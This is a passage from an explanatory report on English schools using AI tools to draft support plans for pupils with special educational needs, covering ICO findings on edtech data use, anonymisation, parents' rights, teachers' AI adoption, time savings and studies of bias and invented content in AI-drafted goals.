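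### What has the regulator found?

Schools depend heavily on what suppliers tell them, and the ICO has found that suppliers are often unsure what they may do. The ICO's *Edtech examined*, published on 24 June 2026, reports on audits of 28 education technology companies in 2024 and 2025. Leiu's *ICO spotlight on Edtech* notes that the products included management information systems and safeguarding tools. Schools keep some of their most sensitive records in these systems.

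Many of the companies described themselves as processors but also used children's information for their own purposes (Government Technology, *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection*). A company that does this becomes a controller for the extra use and needs its own legal ground for it. Almost 70% of the companies failed to recognise when they had become controllers, and some had reused pupils' data for product development, analytics and AI (Turner, *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children’s Data*). Nearly three quarters could not prove that their additional use was fair (Schools Week, *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*).

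Suppose a company drafts Owen's plan on the school's instructions, then studies it along with thousands of others to improve its product. His teacher has used an approved tool as she was meant to, but the company has used his information for a purpose that neither she nor his parents knew about.

The audits were voluntary and covered educational products in general rather than AI drafting, so the percentages may not hold for the tools a SENCO would use to write plans. Schools also cannot check whether their own supplier was one of the 28, because the ICO refused a request to name the companies it audited in 2024 (*IC-393131-T1Y4*, 2025). The 5Rights Foundation's *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children’s data in education technology* describes the results as concerning but unsurprising, because earlier academic research had pointed to many of the same problems.

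MLex's *UK EdTech providers fall short on protecting children's data, regulator finds* (2026) reports that the ICO also found gaps in suppliers' contracts with schools and is preparing a code for the sector. A school controls a supplier mainly through its contract, but Browne Jacobson observes that even trained staff may struggle to understand or negotiate the terms. The Department for Education is consulting on a safety certification scheme for education technology and AI products, and its *Data protection in schools* (2023) now invites schools to comment. A scheme could spare a small primary much of the checking, though its value would depend on what the certifiers test. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, told MPs that checks on documents do not show whether a system operates safely in real conditions. The institute has an interest in this claim because it carries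 out the kind of audit it recommends, but the ICO's findings also suggest that suppliers' own descriptions are a poor guide.

Ten leading AI firms committed to improving data protection after an ICO call for evidence, according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026). A school using a general chatbot would still need its own contract and DPIA.

### Does taking out the name make the data anonymous?

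Removing a pupil's name rarely makes the data anonymous. In a primary school with 30 pupils in each year group, only one Year 3 pupil might have epilepsy. If a teacher types "Year 3 pupil with epilepsy, tired and confused after seizures, needs a plan for catching up on missed work", the prompt leaves out the pupil's name and school, but someone who knows the year group could still identify the pupil.

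The supplier can probably identify the school from the teacher's email address, which narrows the possible pupils to 210. The year group reduces that to 30, and the condition leaves one. Anyone who knows the class could name her, and an outsider would need only one more fact, such as a parent's post about epilepsy on the school's social media page.

Leaving out a pupil's condition may not do much to hide who the pupil is. A note about Owen might mention a Year 3 boy who goes to the language group and whose reading has stalled since the summer. If four of the 30 pupils in the year attend the group, two of them are boys, and only one of those boys has stalled in reading, the note can only be about Owen. Each detail would be harmless on its own, but the presenter warns that "seemingly anonymised" information can identify someone when combined with other details.

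Module 4 suggests replacing names with numbers, such as "child572", and removing geographic and personal information that could identify the learner. Under UK GDPR, swapping the name for a number is only pseudonymisation. If the school keeps a list showing that child572 is Owen, the notes are still personal data in the school's hands, and all the duties above still apply. Using a number is worthwhile because it limits the harm if a prompt leaks, but it does not make an unapproved tool acceptable.

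Data is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. A school can anonymise attendance figures for 210 pupils, though it must watch for groups so small that they could identify a pupil. A support plan is much harder to anonymise because it is meant to describe one child well enough for a supply teacher to help them.

Leaving out a pupil's name does not always make notes anonymous. The DfE's page on generative AI and data protection gives the example of an administrator who enters notes about a pupil's behaviour into a free AI tool, gets a draft email to the parent, and adds the pupil's name and class afterwards. According to the page, the notes contain no personal data. That may be true if they describe something common, such as a forgotten PE kit. But if they describe something unusual, such as the pupil climbing onto the roof during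 an assembly, many local people could identify him without his name.

A teacher whose school has no approved tool can still get some help from AI. She could ask for a blank plan in the school's format, or for ways to help any child who loses track of long instructions, then choose what suits Owen and write his plan herself. She would save less time, but she wouldn't tell the company anything about him.

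### The prompt about three pupils

The biology prompt in Module 4's video on teaching, which has strategies for three pupils attached, seems to conflict with other advice in the video. Shortly before the prompt, the presenter tells teachers planning for a particular pupil to be careful "not to share any personal information about that student". Later, the presenter tells them never to enter SEND information unless they have been advised that it is safe.

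The attachment is very likely to be personal data. It describes what works for three real children in one class, and a busy teacher would probably copy it from the children's support plans and leave the names in. Even without names, a colleague could match each set of strategies to a child.

The presenter does require the teacher to use a tool that the school has approved and that does not train on what she enters. This largely resolves the conflict, because the ban on SEND information has an exception for cleared tools. If the clearance covers SEND information, she can use the prompt.

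But the conditions next to the prompt do not include that last step. A school might approve a tool for planning lessons after a quick check that it does not train on prompts, without considering pupils' needs. A teacher could then meet both conditions and still enter information that nobody had cleared the tool to receive. The warning not to share personal information about a pupil also has no exception for approved tools, so a teacher who took it literally could not use the sample prompt.

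The advice on names has the same problem. In the video on administrative tasks, the presenter says "Never input names or addresses into generative AI" while discussing emails, then recommends the prompt in which a teaching assistant uploads handwritten notes for the tool to sort by pupil. The tool probably couldn't do that without names or substitutes for them.

The most workable reading is that a tool must be approved for the kind of information staff give it. A teacher could enter the three sets of strategies only into a tool cleared for SEND records, not one cleared just for lesson plans. Even then, the teacher should send only what the lesson requires. That might include the fact that one pupil reads better from short paragraphs, but not her name or the psychologist's report.

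### What can families find out?

Every school must give families a privacy notice that states what personal data the school holds, why it uses the data and who receives them. On its generative AI page, the DfE tells schools to include how AI tools collect, process and store data. Pupils are also entitled to an explanation in language they can understand. Owen's teacher, for example, might tell him that a computer program helps her write his plan.

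The notice can still be very general. Stockport Council's *Schools and education privacy notices* tells families in one sentence that the council "may use Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies to support some aspects of this service", and says where to find more detail. A parent who read a similar sentence from a school would know that the school might use AI, but not whether anyone had used it on their own child's plan.

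Neither UK GDPR nor the 2015 SEND Code of Practice requires a school to label an individual plan as AI-drafted. A separate duty to tell people about automated decisions would apply if software made a significant decision about a pupil without real human involvement. The DfE advises staff to "acknowledge or reference the use of generative AI" in their work. In the video on teaching, the presenter says only that staff should consider whether they need to acknowledge it, but in the safety module says that educators should always be transparent about how they use AI. A school that did not disclose its use of AI would be ignoring official advice, but probably not breaking the law if its privacy notice was accurate.

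Parents can make a subject access request for a copy of the personal data the school holds about their child. The right belongs to Owen, but at his age his parents would normally use it for him. In principle, the request covers prompts and discarded drafts about him as well as the final plan, if the school or its supplier still has them. The school normally has a month to reply, though under the 2025 Act it can pause that period while it clarifies an unclear request, and it need only make reasonable and proportionate searches. At a council-maintained school, parents have a separate right to see their child's educational record within 15 school days.

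If the plan says that Owen becomes anxious when routines change, and nobody has ever seen this, his parents can ask the school to correct it. They would have a weaker case for changing a professional's opinion that they simply disagree with, but they could ask the school to record their view beside it. The presenter also lists a right to have data erased, but this does not apply where the school needs the data for its public task, so parents could not usually have an accurate plan deleted.

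They can, however, object to the use of AI. Because the school relies on public task rather than consent, UK GDPR gives Owen a right to object on grounds relating to his own situation, and the school must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A school would struggle to argue that it has a compelling need to draft one child's plan with AI when his teacher could type it. If the school handles an objection badly, the parents can complain to the school, and would normally have to do so before going to the ICO. The school must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days.

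Families are meant to help make the plan, so most should never need these procedures. Staff could mention the AI tool when they meet Owen's parents to agree and review his help. The teacher could write at the foot of the draft: "We used the school's AI tool to turn our notes from 4 November into this plan. Mrs Shah and I have checked it. Please tell us about anything that doesn't sound like Owen."

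Some parents will dislike the use of AI to draft support plans. In a 2025 survey by the parents' charity Parentkind, which the presenter cites in the safety module, only 12% thought AI should be used in lessons, although parents are reportedly more comfortable with teachers using it for administration. A support plan is partly administration, but it is also the school's account of their child. Parents who are told about the AI draft at the meeting can correct it there. If they find out a year later from a subject access request, they may reasonably wonder what else the school has not told them.

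## How widely do schools use AI for this work, and does it save time?

Most teachers in England now use AI for some part of their job, mainly to prepare lessons. It is unclear how many use it for support plans, because the main surveys count such work as administration. AI probably saves time on a first draft. The best evidence is a trial in which teachers who used ChatGPT spent 31% less time planning lessons. For plans about individual pupils, the reported times are mostly people's own estimates, and the saving depends heavily on how long someone spends checking the draft.

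### How much paperwork do SENCOs have?

SENCOs in mainstream schools get about two days a week for the role, and most spend the majority of that time on administration. Boddison, Curran and Moloney (2021) analysed 933 responses in *National SENCO Workforce Survey 2020* and found an average of 2.15 days in primary schools and 2.32 in secondaries. Administration took up most of that time for 78% of primary SENCOs and 63% of secondary SENCOs. The difference may be partly due to clerical help, which 49% of secondary SENCOs had, compared with 15% of primary SENCOs.

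SENCOs do much of this work in the evenings and at weekends. *It's about time* (Curran, Moloney and colleagues, 2018), an earlier survey with more than 1,900 responses, found that 43% of primary SENCOs and 71% of secondary SENCOs worked over nine extra hours a week on SENCO duties. Both surveys are several years old, and struggling SENCOs may have been keener to answer them.

Newer polls suggest little has improved. In a September 2025 Teacher Tapp poll, only 6% of SENCOs felt able to finish their administrative tasks in working hours (Tes' *Only 6 per cent of Sendcos can complete their tasks in work* (2025)). Another 55% worked longer to finish them, and 39% pushed some into the following week. Earlier that year, 64% of the 625 SENCOs who answered the National Education Union's *State of education* survey called their workload unmanageable most or all of the time.

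These figures cover all of a SENCO's paperwork, not just support plans. SENCOs' complaints are often about EHCPs. In the *National SENCO Workload Survey Report* (2020), SENCOs mentioned the time it takes to complete requests for needs assessments and the paperwork that councils require. The guidance most clearly permits using AI for support plans, so AI may help least with the documents SENCOs find most burdensome.

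Some of this administration also needs a SENCO's expertise. Nicole Dempsey, who directs SEND at Dixons Academies Trust, told Tes that it is "paperwork with purpose" and depends on knowing the child, the school and what is available locally. She doubts that cutting the administrative load would make the job much more sustainable, because in many schools other staff leave SEND to the SENCO. If she is right, a drafting tool could save SENCOs some typing without making their job much more sustainable.

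### How many teachers use AI, and for what?

The most quoted figures on teachers' use of AI come from two surveys. IFF Research carried out the *Technology in Schools survey* (2025) for the DfE, covering the 2024–25 school year. According to the news site TechRound, 44% of the 1,211 teachers who answered used generative AI at least sometimes. In the National Education Union's *State of education* survey of February 2026, 76% of the 9,408 teachers in English state schools who answered questions about AI used AI tools in their day-to-day work, up from 53% a year earlier.

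Most of the gap between the DfE's 44% and the union's later figure of 76% is probably real growth. The union's earlier figure, 53%, dates from the same school year as the DfE's, so differences in method might account for about nine points. The other 23 points come from the rise in the union's figure over the following year.

The nine-point difference could have several causes. The DfE's figure is for generative AI, while the union asked about "AI tools", which some teachers may have taken to include older software. The union also surveyed only its own members. It weighted the answers to match the national workforce, but weighting by factors such as age and type of school would not correct the result if members with strong views on AI were more likely to reply.

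Neither figure means that teachers use AI constantly, and the 76% could include a teacher who used it only once. In a poll of 1,023 teachers for the education technology exhibition Bett, 26% used it weekly and 8% daily (Tes). Third Space Learning's *AI in schools* cites Teacher Tapp polling in which only about one in five teachers had used AI to plan their most recent lesson. Third Space Learning sells an AI maths tutor, so it has no obvious reason to play down these numbers.

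| Task | DfE survey, 2024–25 | Union survey, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating resources | – | 61% |
| Planning lessons | 35% | 41% |
| Administration | 20% | 38% |
| Written feedback, such as reports | 15% | – |
| Marking | 5% | 7% |

A support plan would probably count as administration, along with emails, minutes and letters about school trips, so the share of all teachers who draft support plans with AI is likely to be well below 38%. SENCOs may use AI more than their colleagues. About two thirds of primary SENCOs sat on their school's leadership team in 2020. In the union's survey, 55% of school leaders used AI for administration, against 35% of classroom teachers.

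A more direct figure is available for the United States, where school staff write an individualized education program (also IEP) for each pupil in special education. Unlike an English support plan, it is legally binding. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, found that 57% of special education teachers used AI to help develop an IEP or a 504 plan, which sets out adjustments for a disabled pupil, in 2024–25, up 18 points in a year. The figure appears on the website of Panorama Education, which sells software to schools. "Help" could mean anything from rewording one target to drafting the whole document, but the increase suggests that this use can spread quickly among people with many plans to write.

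School rules have not kept up with the use of AI. In the February survey, 49% of teachers told the National Education Union that their school had no AI policy for staff or pupils. Some of these schools may have a policy that the teacher has not seen, but a teacher who does not know of a policy is unlikely to know which AI tool, if any, the school has approved for pupils' SEND records.

### What are schools and trusts doing?

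The most specific English example in the guidance is a tool at Barton Peveril Sixth Form that summarises students' files for exam access arrangements. It also enters each student's condition and usual way of working into the college's main database. Chris Loveday, the vice principal, says in the Department for Education's video that this has cut administration by "something like an hour a student". The college's SENCO has also built a small AI agent to extract key information from datasets.

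The hour is the college's own estimate, and Loveday does not say whether it allows for checking the results. The estimate also comes from an unusual situation, because a sixth form takes in students from many schools at once, each with a file that nobody at the college has read. Owen's teacher has taught him for months, so AI would save her much less reading.

Several academy trusts are trying AI in their SEND work. Tes' *3 ways MATs are using AI to tackle SEND pressures* (2026) describes trusts that use it to support staff who work with pupils with SEND. In the South West, the software company Teachmate (2026) gave more than 50 staff at Cornerstones Academy Trust, Ted Wragg Trust and Kernow Learning free access to its product. The SEND working group used it in speech and language therapy sessions. This is closer to running Owen's language group than to drafting his support plan, and the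 account of its success comes from Teachmate itself.

Trust leaders are more guarded about the benefits. *Exploring multi-academy trust approaches to artificial intelligence* (Wielar and Andrews, 2026), written for the Education Policy Institute, a research organisation, draws on a review of 20 articles and reports and on two discussions with trust leaders and others in late 2025. Participants reported a gap between what suppliers promise and what happens when a trust uses the product. Trusts mostly judge AI by surveys, staff feedback and anecdotes, which make it hard to separate the software's effect from everything else going on in a school. Larger trusts sometimes run or pay for proper evaluations, but small ones rarely can.

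Many therefore rely on one another. Kelly (2025) reports in *Edtech decision-making and inclusive practice* that school staff swap recommendations in WhatsApp groups, and that people at her discussions worried about confirmation bias. Her report, also for the Education Policy Institute, had backing from Sync, a school technology supplier.

Some trusts have saved SENCOs' time by reorganising the work. Before a council names a school in an EHCP, it consults schools about whether they could meet the child's needs, and up to seven SENCOs in one trust might reply about the same pupil. River Learning Trust agreed with Oxfordshire that its schools would prioritise their replies by parents' preference or by distance. Katherine Walsh, the trust's director of inclusion, said that each consultation handled this way saves SENCOs two hours (Chantler-Hicks, in *'Burnt out and isolated'*). This is also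 the trust's own estimate, and the article does not mention AI. But the saving is twice Barton Peveril's figure, and it avoids the checking that an AI draft would need.

### What did the lesson-planning trial find?

The strongest evidence on time comes from a 2024 trial by the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in schools. Researchers randomly assigned some teachers to plan lessons with ChatGPT and gave them an online guide to using it. These teachers spent over 25 minutes less on planning lessons and preparing resources than teachers who did not use AI, a reduction of 31%. The quality of the materials did not differ significantly between the two groups. Third Space Learning gives the saving as a weekly average, which implies that planning took about 80 minutes a week without ChatGPT and about 55 with it.

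Random assignment makes this trial much better evidence than a college's estimate. Teachers who choose to use AI may already plan faster or have easier classes to plan for, and random assignment tends to spread these differences across both groups. But the trial tested ChatGPT together with a guide, so teachers who get a login and no training might save less time. And finding no significant difference in quality does not prove that the two sets of lessons were equally good.

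The trial also used the ChatGPT of 2024. Today's models are considerably more capable, so teachers might now save more on the same task.

More importantly, the EEF tested lesson planning, not support plans. A chatbot can write a decent lesson on photosynthesis from general knowledge, because the lesson can be much the same in any school. Owen's plan depends on facts that only his school and family have, and his teacher must enter them at the start and check them at the end. The 31% saving is a reasonable first guess for support plans, but the true figure could be higher because plans are repetitive, or lower because the details matter more.

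### How long does an individual plan take?

Most published times for writing individual plans come from the United States. Celeste, a special education teacher, told Edutopia that a solid IEP could take four to six hours without AI, and that AI had cut this by more than half. She gives ChatGPT detailed observations of the pupil, without the name, and asks it to organise her notes, draft goals and suggest ways of measuring progress. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reports a similar reduction across a school district.

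A California teacher named Acebu used to need about 45 minutes to write three or four goals for one pupil, according to Michigan Public (2026). Part of that time went on searching a binder of the state's education standards for one that matched each goal, a task well suited to AI. Support plans in England do not have to be matched to such standards, so teachers there would save less time this way.

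In the United States, Coleman and Waterfield began with the theory that using AI to help write individualized education programs (IEPs) could free up time and attention for teaching, but the comparison that Education Week (2025) describes looked at the quality of the plans' goals.

Halving the time would be a larger saving than the EEF's 31%, and it may be realistic for a long American document. But Celeste has no record of how long the same plans would have taken her without AI, and someone who likes a tool enough to use it every week is not the best judge of how much time it saves. A school could get better evidence fairly easily by asking staff to time 20 plans, choosing at random which ten to draft with AI, and including the time spent checking in the total.

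### How much of the saving does checking use up?

Suppose Owen's teacher needs 60 minutes to write his plan herself, once everyone has agreed what help he will get. With an approved AI tool, she spends ten minutes gathering her notes and writing the prompt, and the draft arrives in seconds. This saves 50 minutes, minus the time she or the SENCO spends checking and rewriting the draft.

The average primary school described earlier has about 32 pupils on SEN support. If staff revise each pupil's plan three times a year, they make about 96 revisions a year.

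| Checking and rewriting, per plan | Total time with AI | Saved per plan | Saved over 96 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 72 hours |
| 25 minutes | 35 minutes | 25 minutes | 40 hours |
| 50 minutes | 60 minutes | Nothing | Nothing |

These times are invented, and a light revision of last term's plan would take far less than an hour, so there would be less time to save. Even so, 40 hours a year is worth having. That is about an hour a week in term time, shared between the SENCO and the class teachers, when the average primary SENCO has about 16 hours a week for the whole role. Choosing a tool, assessing the data risks and training staff would also take time, which the school would have to subtract from the saving. A small school would spread that time over fewer plans.

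The table also shows that cutting the check from 25 minutes to five saves the school another 32 hours a year, so the staff with the least time have the most to gain from rushing it. A school may report a very large saving because its tool is excellent or because staff have stopped reading the drafts properly.

The trust leaders who spoke to Wielar and Andrews expected any time saved to fill up with more work, and some thought that greater efficiency could make burnout worse. The leaders also mentioned parents who use AI to write complaints, which staff then have to answer. A headteacher who wants SENCOs to spend the saved time with pupils and families would probably have to protect it on the timetable. River Learning Trust already tries to keep half of its SENCOs' time for being in classrooms and overseeing pupils' extra help.

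## How good are AI drafts, and do they describe the child or the diagnosis?

AI tools can write clear, measurable targets. In two small trials, teachers who used ChatGPT wrote higher-scoring targets than teachers who did not, but a third study found no significant difference. Whether a plan describes the child depends largely on what staff tell the tool. If staff enter only a diagnosis, the tool tends to describe a typical pupil with that diagnosis, and may add a stereotype about boys or girls. Many human-written plans are generic too, so a school should compare AI drafts with the plans it already has.

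### What makes a support plan good?

A good support plan describes the pupil's needs precisely, sets measurable targets, specifies help that staff can give, and includes the views of the pupil and parents. "Owen has a language difficulty" would fit thousands of children, whereas a supply teacher who reads "Owen carries out the first half of a spoken instruction and loses the rest" knows what to expect.

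Teachers often check targets against SMART: specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026) says that in the United States, a goal in an IEP must also identify the pupil's current level and be specific enough to guide teaching. Owen's target is to follow a three-step instruction without help in most lessons by Easter. That is fairly good, but it should also state how many steps he manages now and replace "most" with a figure.

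Support that looks sensible in one pupil's plan can be impossible to provide when many classmates' plans include it too. Danielle Waterfield, a University of Virginia researcher who used to teach special education, told Edutopia about a colleague with a class of 30 in which 20 pupils' plans included preferential seating. A tool that drafts one plan at a time cannot allow for this unless someone describes the rest of the class.

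Only the pupil and parents can provide their views. If nobody has asked Owen about the language group, a sentence in the draft about how much he enjoys it is made up.

Researchers have mostly tested the targets, which are the easiest of these parts to score.

### Is a support plan workload or pedagogy?

Plant, Leonard and Coleman, in *Use AI for workload, not pedagogy*, assessed AI-generated responses to SEND scenarios. They concluded that, for now, teachers should use AI to reduce their workload, not to decide how to teach. All three work for Proxima Education, and their article appeared in the journal of the Chartered College of Teaching, which also helped develop the guidance.

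Writing a support plan involves some workload, such as typing up what Owen's teacher, the SENCO and his parents have agreed. It also involves pedagogy, such as choosing a language group over another kind of help or deciding how far he should get by Easter.

A teacher who wants only help with typing can easily end up with a draft that includes teaching decisions she didn't make. If her notes mention a language group but not how often it meets, the draft may include "twice a week for 30 minutes". A draft can also lower expectations without anyone intending it, for instance by suggesting shorter texts for Owen all year when he needs to learn to read longer ones.

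A teacher can follow both the guidance and Plant and colleagues' article if the adults first decide what help the pupil will get, how much, and what target it should meet. The two differ on whether she should ask the tool for ideas. The guidance lets AI inform decisions about teaching as long as staff make them, while Plant and colleagues would have her rely on her own expertise and that of her colleagues. Their evidence is most relevant to asking for ideas, because they tested responses to scenarios rather than finished plans.

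### How do AI-written targets score?

The highest scores come from Rakap and Balikci (2024), in *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism*. They randomly assigned 30 special education teachers to work with or without ChatGPT. Both groups received written guidelines on SMART goals, and the ChatGPT group also got a handout on using the tool. According to the news site GovTech, the 15 teachers with ChatGPT scored between 9.1 and 10 out of 10, and the other 15 scored between 5.5 and 9.2.

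Rakap's *Chatting With GPT* (2024) describes a similar trial with 22 novice special education teachers, who were also writing goals for autistic children. Those using ChatGPT wrote better goals in less time.

Waterfield's 2025 study found no statistically significant difference in quality between goals that special educators wrote themselves and goals they drafted with ChatGPT, Education Week reports. The 56 educators, from 22 US states, used the same profile of a pupil's disability, past performance and areas of need for both sets. Experienced special educators rated the goals on six qualities, including clarity, measurability and timeliness. Most of the participating teachers thought the ChatGPT goals were as good as a teacher's or better.

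Experience may explain part of the difference. The teachers in Waterfield's study already knew how to write a goal, so they had less to gain than Rakap's novices. If so, AI would help most where new teachers write the plans, but new teachers are also the least able to tell whether a draft is right.

All three studies used older versions of ChatGPT, and the two trials covered only autistic children. GovTech reports that another researcher, Harkins-Brown, planned to repeat the preschool trial with teachers of older children who have learning disabilities.

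The bigger limitation is that a goal can score well and still be wrong for the child. "By Easter, Owen will greet a classmate on four mornings out of five" is specific, measurable and time-bound, but it is useless because Owen already greets everyone. A rater who knows him only from a one-page description could easily give it full marks.

In the preschool trial, goals written with ChatGPT scored better, but the scores do not show whether those goals suited the children. Teachers with ChatGPT wrote a larger share of goals about communication, social skills, motor and sensory skills, and self-care. The other teachers wrote more about early academic skills and behaviour. Perhaps ChatGPT helped its users notice needs they would have missed. But communication, social and sensory difficulties are also textbook features of autism, so some of those goals may have come from the diagnosis.

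### What happens when the tool has only a label?

A language model given little except the words "dyslexic pupil" tends to produce what people usually write about dyslexic pupils. Matthew Wemyss, a school leader in Bucharest, makes this point about lesson planning in the Department for Education's Module 4. He says a teacher who asks for a lesson on a topic gets the most probable version of it because the tool "doesn't know your context".

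A plan that lists the most common difficulties can be wrong for most pupils. Suppose that 60% of the dyslexic pupils in a school read slowly, 60% struggle with spelling, and 60% lose track of instructions. A draft that lists all three difficulties is more likely than not to be right about each one. But if the difficulties were independent, only about 22% of the pupils would have all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Such difficulties often occur together, so the real figure would be higher, but the draft would still contain a mistake about many of the pupils.

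Victoria Hedlund, an AI bias researcher who appears in the guidance, says in Module 4 that prompts mentioning autism, ADHD or dyslexia usually produce a "deficit lens", meaning a focus on what the child cannot do. She has also noticed that image tools asked for an autistic child tend to draw one sitting alone in ear defenders. In the Department for Education's safety module she says that a tool given an EHCP "will pick social stories for girls and Lego therapy for boys". Social stories are short accounts of everyday situations that help a child know what to expect. In Lego therapy, children practise communication by building models together, each with a set role. Schools use both with autistic pupils, and either might suit a particular child, but the tool is wrong to choose by sex.

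Hedlund argues that a name and a label give the tool some context but not enough, so it falls back on "statistical norms". Her explanation is plausible, but it comes from one researcher, and she does not tell viewers which tools she used or how often she tried each prompt.

Published tests support the general pattern, though not that particular pair of therapies. In *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*, Mian and Obinna (2025) tested two American products that write IEPs, MagicSchool and Playground IEP. The researchers were Georgetown University students, supervised in a lab that checks whether technology products comply with the law. In one test, they gave MagicSchool descriptions of two autistic pupils that were identical except for gender. Although the prompts mentioned no interests, the boy's plan credited him with strengths in technology and science,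 while the girl's did not direct her towards those subjects.

MagicSchool's plans for both autistic pupils also listed problems with social communication, sensory input and changes of activity. Many autistic children have such problems, but nobody had said that these two did. When a prompt to Playground IEP left out essential information, the output supplied a guess, "Let's assume the grade level is 5th grade". That guess was at least marked as one, whereas MagicSchool's plans presented the invented difficulties as facts about the child.

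Mian and Obinna never got the same plan twice from the same prompt. For a ten-year-old Jewish pupil with ADHD, one version offered a quiet space for prayer and another a monthly discussion group on religion and culture. Variation is not a fault in itself, since two teachers might also write different plans for one child. But a teacher could explain her choices from what she knows of the pupil, while the differences between these plans came from chance.

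These examples show what such products can do, but not how often, because the students' summary gives few counts. The students tested demonstration versions in 2025, and the companies may have improved them since. *From Chalkboards to Algorithms* (Smith, Obinna and colleagues, 2025), from the wider project, advised schools to delay widespread use of sensitive AI tools until staff have been thoroughly trained in the tools' limits and biases.

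Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, ran a larger test on behaviour plans using tools from MagicSchool and Google, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025). Researchers entered the same description of a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, 50 times with names associated with white children and 50 times with names associated with Black children. Privacy International notes in a summary under the same title that the pupils with white-associated names got strategies for calming the situation, while the others got "immediate" responses. The companies said they could not reproduce the results.

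A teacher who drafts one plan would never see this difference, because it appears only when someone compares many plans. But leaving the pupil's name out of the prompt, which the guidance already recommends for privacy, should remove this cue. Other details, such as a religion or a home language, might affect the drafts in a similar way.

The guidance's safety module recommends Common Sense Media's AI risk assessments. One of them, *AI Teacher Assistants*, advises teachers to avoid using AI to generate IEPs or behaviour plans, because these documents bring together information from many sources over a long period, while the tools work from very little. This advice is stricter than the guidance itself. An English support plan is shorter and has less legal force than an IEP, which may justify some of the difference, but the objection about limited information applies to both.

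The evidence is mixed. Hedlund herself says that developers have largely fixed the cruder kind of bias, such as assuming that the boy came top in a test and the girl bottom. Mian and Obinna found that both products used deficit language more often for mental health conditions than for physical or complex neurological ones. AI drafts may therefore be more likely to focus on deficits when the pupil is anxious than when the pupil is autistic.

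The safety module also quotes the OECD's *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support students with special education needs* (2025), a working paper that reviews AI tools for these pupils and does not represent the OECD's official view. The paper warns that people with special educational needs face a higher risk from "compounded biases", for example in automated diagnosis. A tool drafting a support plan might make one wrong assumption about a girl because she is autistic and another because she is a girl. This is a good reason to test tools on pupils who belong to more than one group, but the paper does not measure how often drafting tools get these pupils' plans wrong.

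### One pupil, two prompts

The guidance advises staff to describe needs, "not diagnosis labels", when they write prompts. Beth, another invented pupil, shows what difference this makes. Her teacher could simply ask for a support plan for "a dyslexic pupil in Year 5". Or she could write this:

> Turn these notes into a one-page support plan for a pupil in Year 5. She reads most words correctly but slowly, at about 60 words a minute. She understands much more when someone reads the text to her, and she explains science well aloud. Coloured overlays made no difference last year. Reading a short passage several times with an adult took her from 48 words a minute to 60 in six weeks. She hates reading aloud to the class and wants to read the same books as her friends. Her parents say homework takes an hour. We have agreed 15 minutes of repeated reading with a teaching assistant on Tuesdays and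 Thursdays, audiobooks of the class novels, and a target of 75 words a minute by Easter. Do not add any needs, help or targets that are not in these notes.

The drafts might differ like this. Both are invented, but the one from the label follows the patterns in the tests above.

| Part of the plan | From the label | From the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Difficulties with reading, spelling and memory | Reads accurately but slowly, and understands well when listening |
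| Strengths | Creative, a visual thinker | Explains science well aloud |
| Help | Coloured overlays, extra time, a seat near the front | Repeated reading twice a week, audiobooks of class novels |
| Target | Read with 80% accuracy by the end of term | Go from 60 to 75 words a minute by Easter |
| Pupil's view | "I sometimes find reading tricky" | Doesn't want to read aloud to the class, and wants her friends' books |

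The draft based on the diagnosis looks reasonable, but it does not fit Beth. The school has already tried overlays, and they did not work. She reads most words correctly, so she may well meet the accuracy target before the plan starts. The memory problem and the quotation are both guesses.

The second prompt does not contain the word "dyslexic", and the plan is no worse without it. Naming the diagnosis is still useful in some prompts, such as one asking for a staff guide to dyslexia. A plan for a pupil with epilepsy may also need to name the condition because it affects what is safe.

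Most of the improvement comes from work that Beth's teacher did before she opened the tool. She had timed the reading, tried two kinds of help and asked Beth what she wanted. Casey Celeste, the American teacher who says AI more than halved her time on IEPs, works in a similar way. She told Edutopia that she starts with a "brain dump" of everything she knows. The result often sounds "professional and perfectly worded", but it draws on her own knowledge. Yuan and Hart Barnett (2026) recommend much the same approach in *Teaching Exceptional Children*, showing teachers how to prompt ChatGPT with an autistic six- or seven-year-old's own strengths and needs.

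Some developers are trying to build this step into the software. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a system in Taiwan that turns the transcript of a parent-teacher conversation into a series of SMART goals. This gives the model a family's account to work from, but the developers still list invented content among the main obstacles. Beth's teacher should also expect the tool to break her last instruction sometimes.

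The American studies are consistent with this. In Waterfield's study, teachers gave ChatGPT a full pupil profile, and its goals were rated about as highly as the teachers' own. Mian and Obinna used prompts as short as "7th grader with dyslexia", and the products' output included made-up information. The two studies used different tools and measured different things, so the contrast is only suggestive.

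The better prompt also reveals far more about Beth, so her teacher should use it only in a tool cleared for SEND information. A brain dump like Celeste's would include more information than the plan needs.

### Are plans that people write any better?

Teachers wrote generic plans long before chatbots, and parents have complained about them for years. Olivia Coleman of the University of Central Florida, who worked with Waterfield on the ChatGPT study, is reviewing 1,100 anonymised IEPs from before AI tools were widely available. She told Education Week that she can often tell when one teacher wrote a group of plans, because they repeat the same phrases and objectives. Many American teachers use software with menus of ready-made goals that they can add with a click.

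Some of the faults in AI drafts also appear in plans that people write. Most of the plans that Mian and Obinna generated counted a pupil as successful at 80%, whatever the skill, and critics have complained of the same thing in plans written by people. An 80% success rate may be a fair target for spelling, but it is too low for crossing the road safely.

Teachers who write poor plans may still know their pupils well. In the NEU's *Using AI to transform personalised learning for pupils with SEND*, a teacher argues that the real shortage is of "time, clarity, and capacity". A tired teacher who copies last year's targets might write a much better plan if she could dictate what she knows and have an AI tool organise it. This may be one reason why 64% of parents in a Center for Democracy and Technology survey of 336 American parents of children with plans thought it a good idea for teachers to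 use AI in developing them.

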